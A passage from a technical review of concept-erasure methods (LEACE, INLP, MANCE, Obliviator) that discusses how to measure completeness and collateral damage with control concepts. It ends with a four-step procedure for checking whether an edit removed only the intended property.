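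Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a concept may not be an effective way to study what a model uses. But a low completeness score doesn't show that grammatical number can still be recovered from the edited vectors. If a validation probe assigns probability 1 to singular for half of these vectors and to plural for the other half, and is right only half the time, its accuracy is at chance but completeness is 0. This could easily happen, because every subject in a real sentence has a number, so the probe was not trained on vectors like the edited ones. Canby and colleagues mention this mismatch as a possible explanation. Training a new probe on the edited vectors would show whether they still contain information about number.

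The comparison also leaves out LEACE and mean projection and covers only one pair of properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to two other language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but compared only methods that switch a property.

### Damage to other concepts

Measuring selectivity requires a list of properties to preserve, but two broader tests do not. One, from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), gives the model the true labels of the erased property alongside the edited vectors. If performance recovers, losing that property can explain the damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran this test for three grammatical properties, BERT's accuracy at predicting words returned to 96.6–96.8% after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP it reached only 87.1% for grammatical relations and 92.2% for detailed part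 of speech, so INLP had also removed something else. But recovery doesn't prove that an edit was precise, because the model may use the labels to make up for other information it has lost.

Another way to check is to test the edited vectors on unrelated tasks. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove a document's source or language from text embeddings, so that documents on the same subject would be close together. In one multilingual search, the share of documents whose counterpart came first in the results rose from 18% to 83%. The fitted erasers caused no loss of performance on standard benchmarks with unfamiliar texts. This is good evidence against general damage, but an average over many tasks could easily hide the loss of one narrow feature.

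A *control concept* is a labelled property that the edit should leave alone. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (July 2026) ran the largest test of named controls in *MANCE*, covering 119 settings. They trained new probes for each control before and after the edit, and counted any drop in accuracy as damage. Thirty-nine settings used text, with three concepts in each of 13 language models. Each concept had its own control, such as profession when they erased gender from biographies. The other 80 settings used the CelebA photographs. They erased each of 40 attributes and measured the damage twice, once on the five other attributes most correlated with the target and once on the five least correlated. For the label "male", the most correlated attributes include lipstick, heavy makeup and having no beard.

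Avitan and colleagues' own eraser, MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each vector to weaken the probe's prediction. It moves vectors only in directions in which similar unedited vectors vary, to try to preserve everything else. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes two directions in which the groups differ in variance. To compare erasers, they set a limit on the average drop in control accuracy and look for the step that best hides the target within that limit. The table shows the number of image attributes, out of 40, for which each eraser had a step within the limit.

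| Controls | Largest drop allowed | MANCE++ | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five least correlated | 1 point | 39 | 15 |
| Five least correlated | 3 points | 40 | 29 |
| Five most correlated | 1 point | 19 | 2 |
| Five most correlated | 3 points | 34 | 15 |

How much damage an eraser appears to do depends heavily on the choice of controls. With a limit of one point, MANCE++ appears to do almost no damage when the controls are unrelated to the target, but it exceeds the limit for more than half of the attributes when the controls are closely related. Reporting only unrelated controls would therefore miss most of the damage.

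On the text data, with a limit of five points, MANCE++ reduced a new nonlinear probe's accuracy to within half a point of that achieved by always guessing the most common label in 34 of the 38 settings where it met the limit. LEACE did so in 5 of 39, as expected, since it guards only against linear predictors. The comparison somewhat favours methods that work in many steps over LEACE, which has only one, because Avitan and colleagues chose the best step using the same test examples they used to report results.

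A drop in accuracy on a correlated control is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose an eraser makes the vectors completely independent of gender in the 1,000 biographies. Any classifier using those vectors must then label the same share of women and men as nurses. But 80% of the women are nurses and only 20% of the men, so the classifier must get at least 300 of the 1,000 people wrong, which limits its accuracy at predicting profession to 70%. A test that allows accuracy on such a control to drop by only a few points would therefore reject every eraser that fully hides gender.

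Avitan and colleagues also state that the other concepts in a representation are usually unknown, and that their measure covers only the controls they listed. Averaging can hide damage even to those controls, since a mean drop of one point over five controls could come from a five-point drop in just one of them.

### A checking procedure

An edit can depart from the intended concept at three points: when the label is chosen, when the erased subspace is derived from the labels, and when the eraser is applied to data outside the fitting sample. The following checks cover all three, using examples held out from fitting.

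1. **Test with labels from another source.** This checks whether the label captured the concept. If the eraser used pronouns, try to predict gender as people report it themselves. If it used dialect, try self-reported race. Train both linear and nonlinear probes on the edited vectors. On 400 test examples split evenly between two groups, a probe at chance will usually score within 5 points of 50%. A clearly higher score for the new label, when the original label is at chance, means that the original label missed part of the concept.

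2. **Test named correlates as controls.** This checks whether the erased subspace includes too much. List the features most likely to accompany the label, including the most strongly correlated ones, and report the change in accuracy for each separately. Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much loss to expect from the size of the edit alone. If a feature loses more than its association with the concept requires, balancing the fitting data against that feature may help.

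3. **Test a classifier known not to use the concept.** This also concerns the step from labels to subspace, but it can catch damage to features that nobody listed. If the classifier's accuracy falls or its scores begin to depend on the concept, as happened with INLP in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the edit has changed task features too.

4. **Test within task groups.** This checks whether the edit holds up on new data, among nurses and among surgeons separately. Use both linear and nonlinear probes. If linear probes succeed within a group on new examples but not on the fitting data, the eraser probably needs more examples from that group. If they succeed on both, more data won't help, and an eraser fitted within task groups is a better choice.
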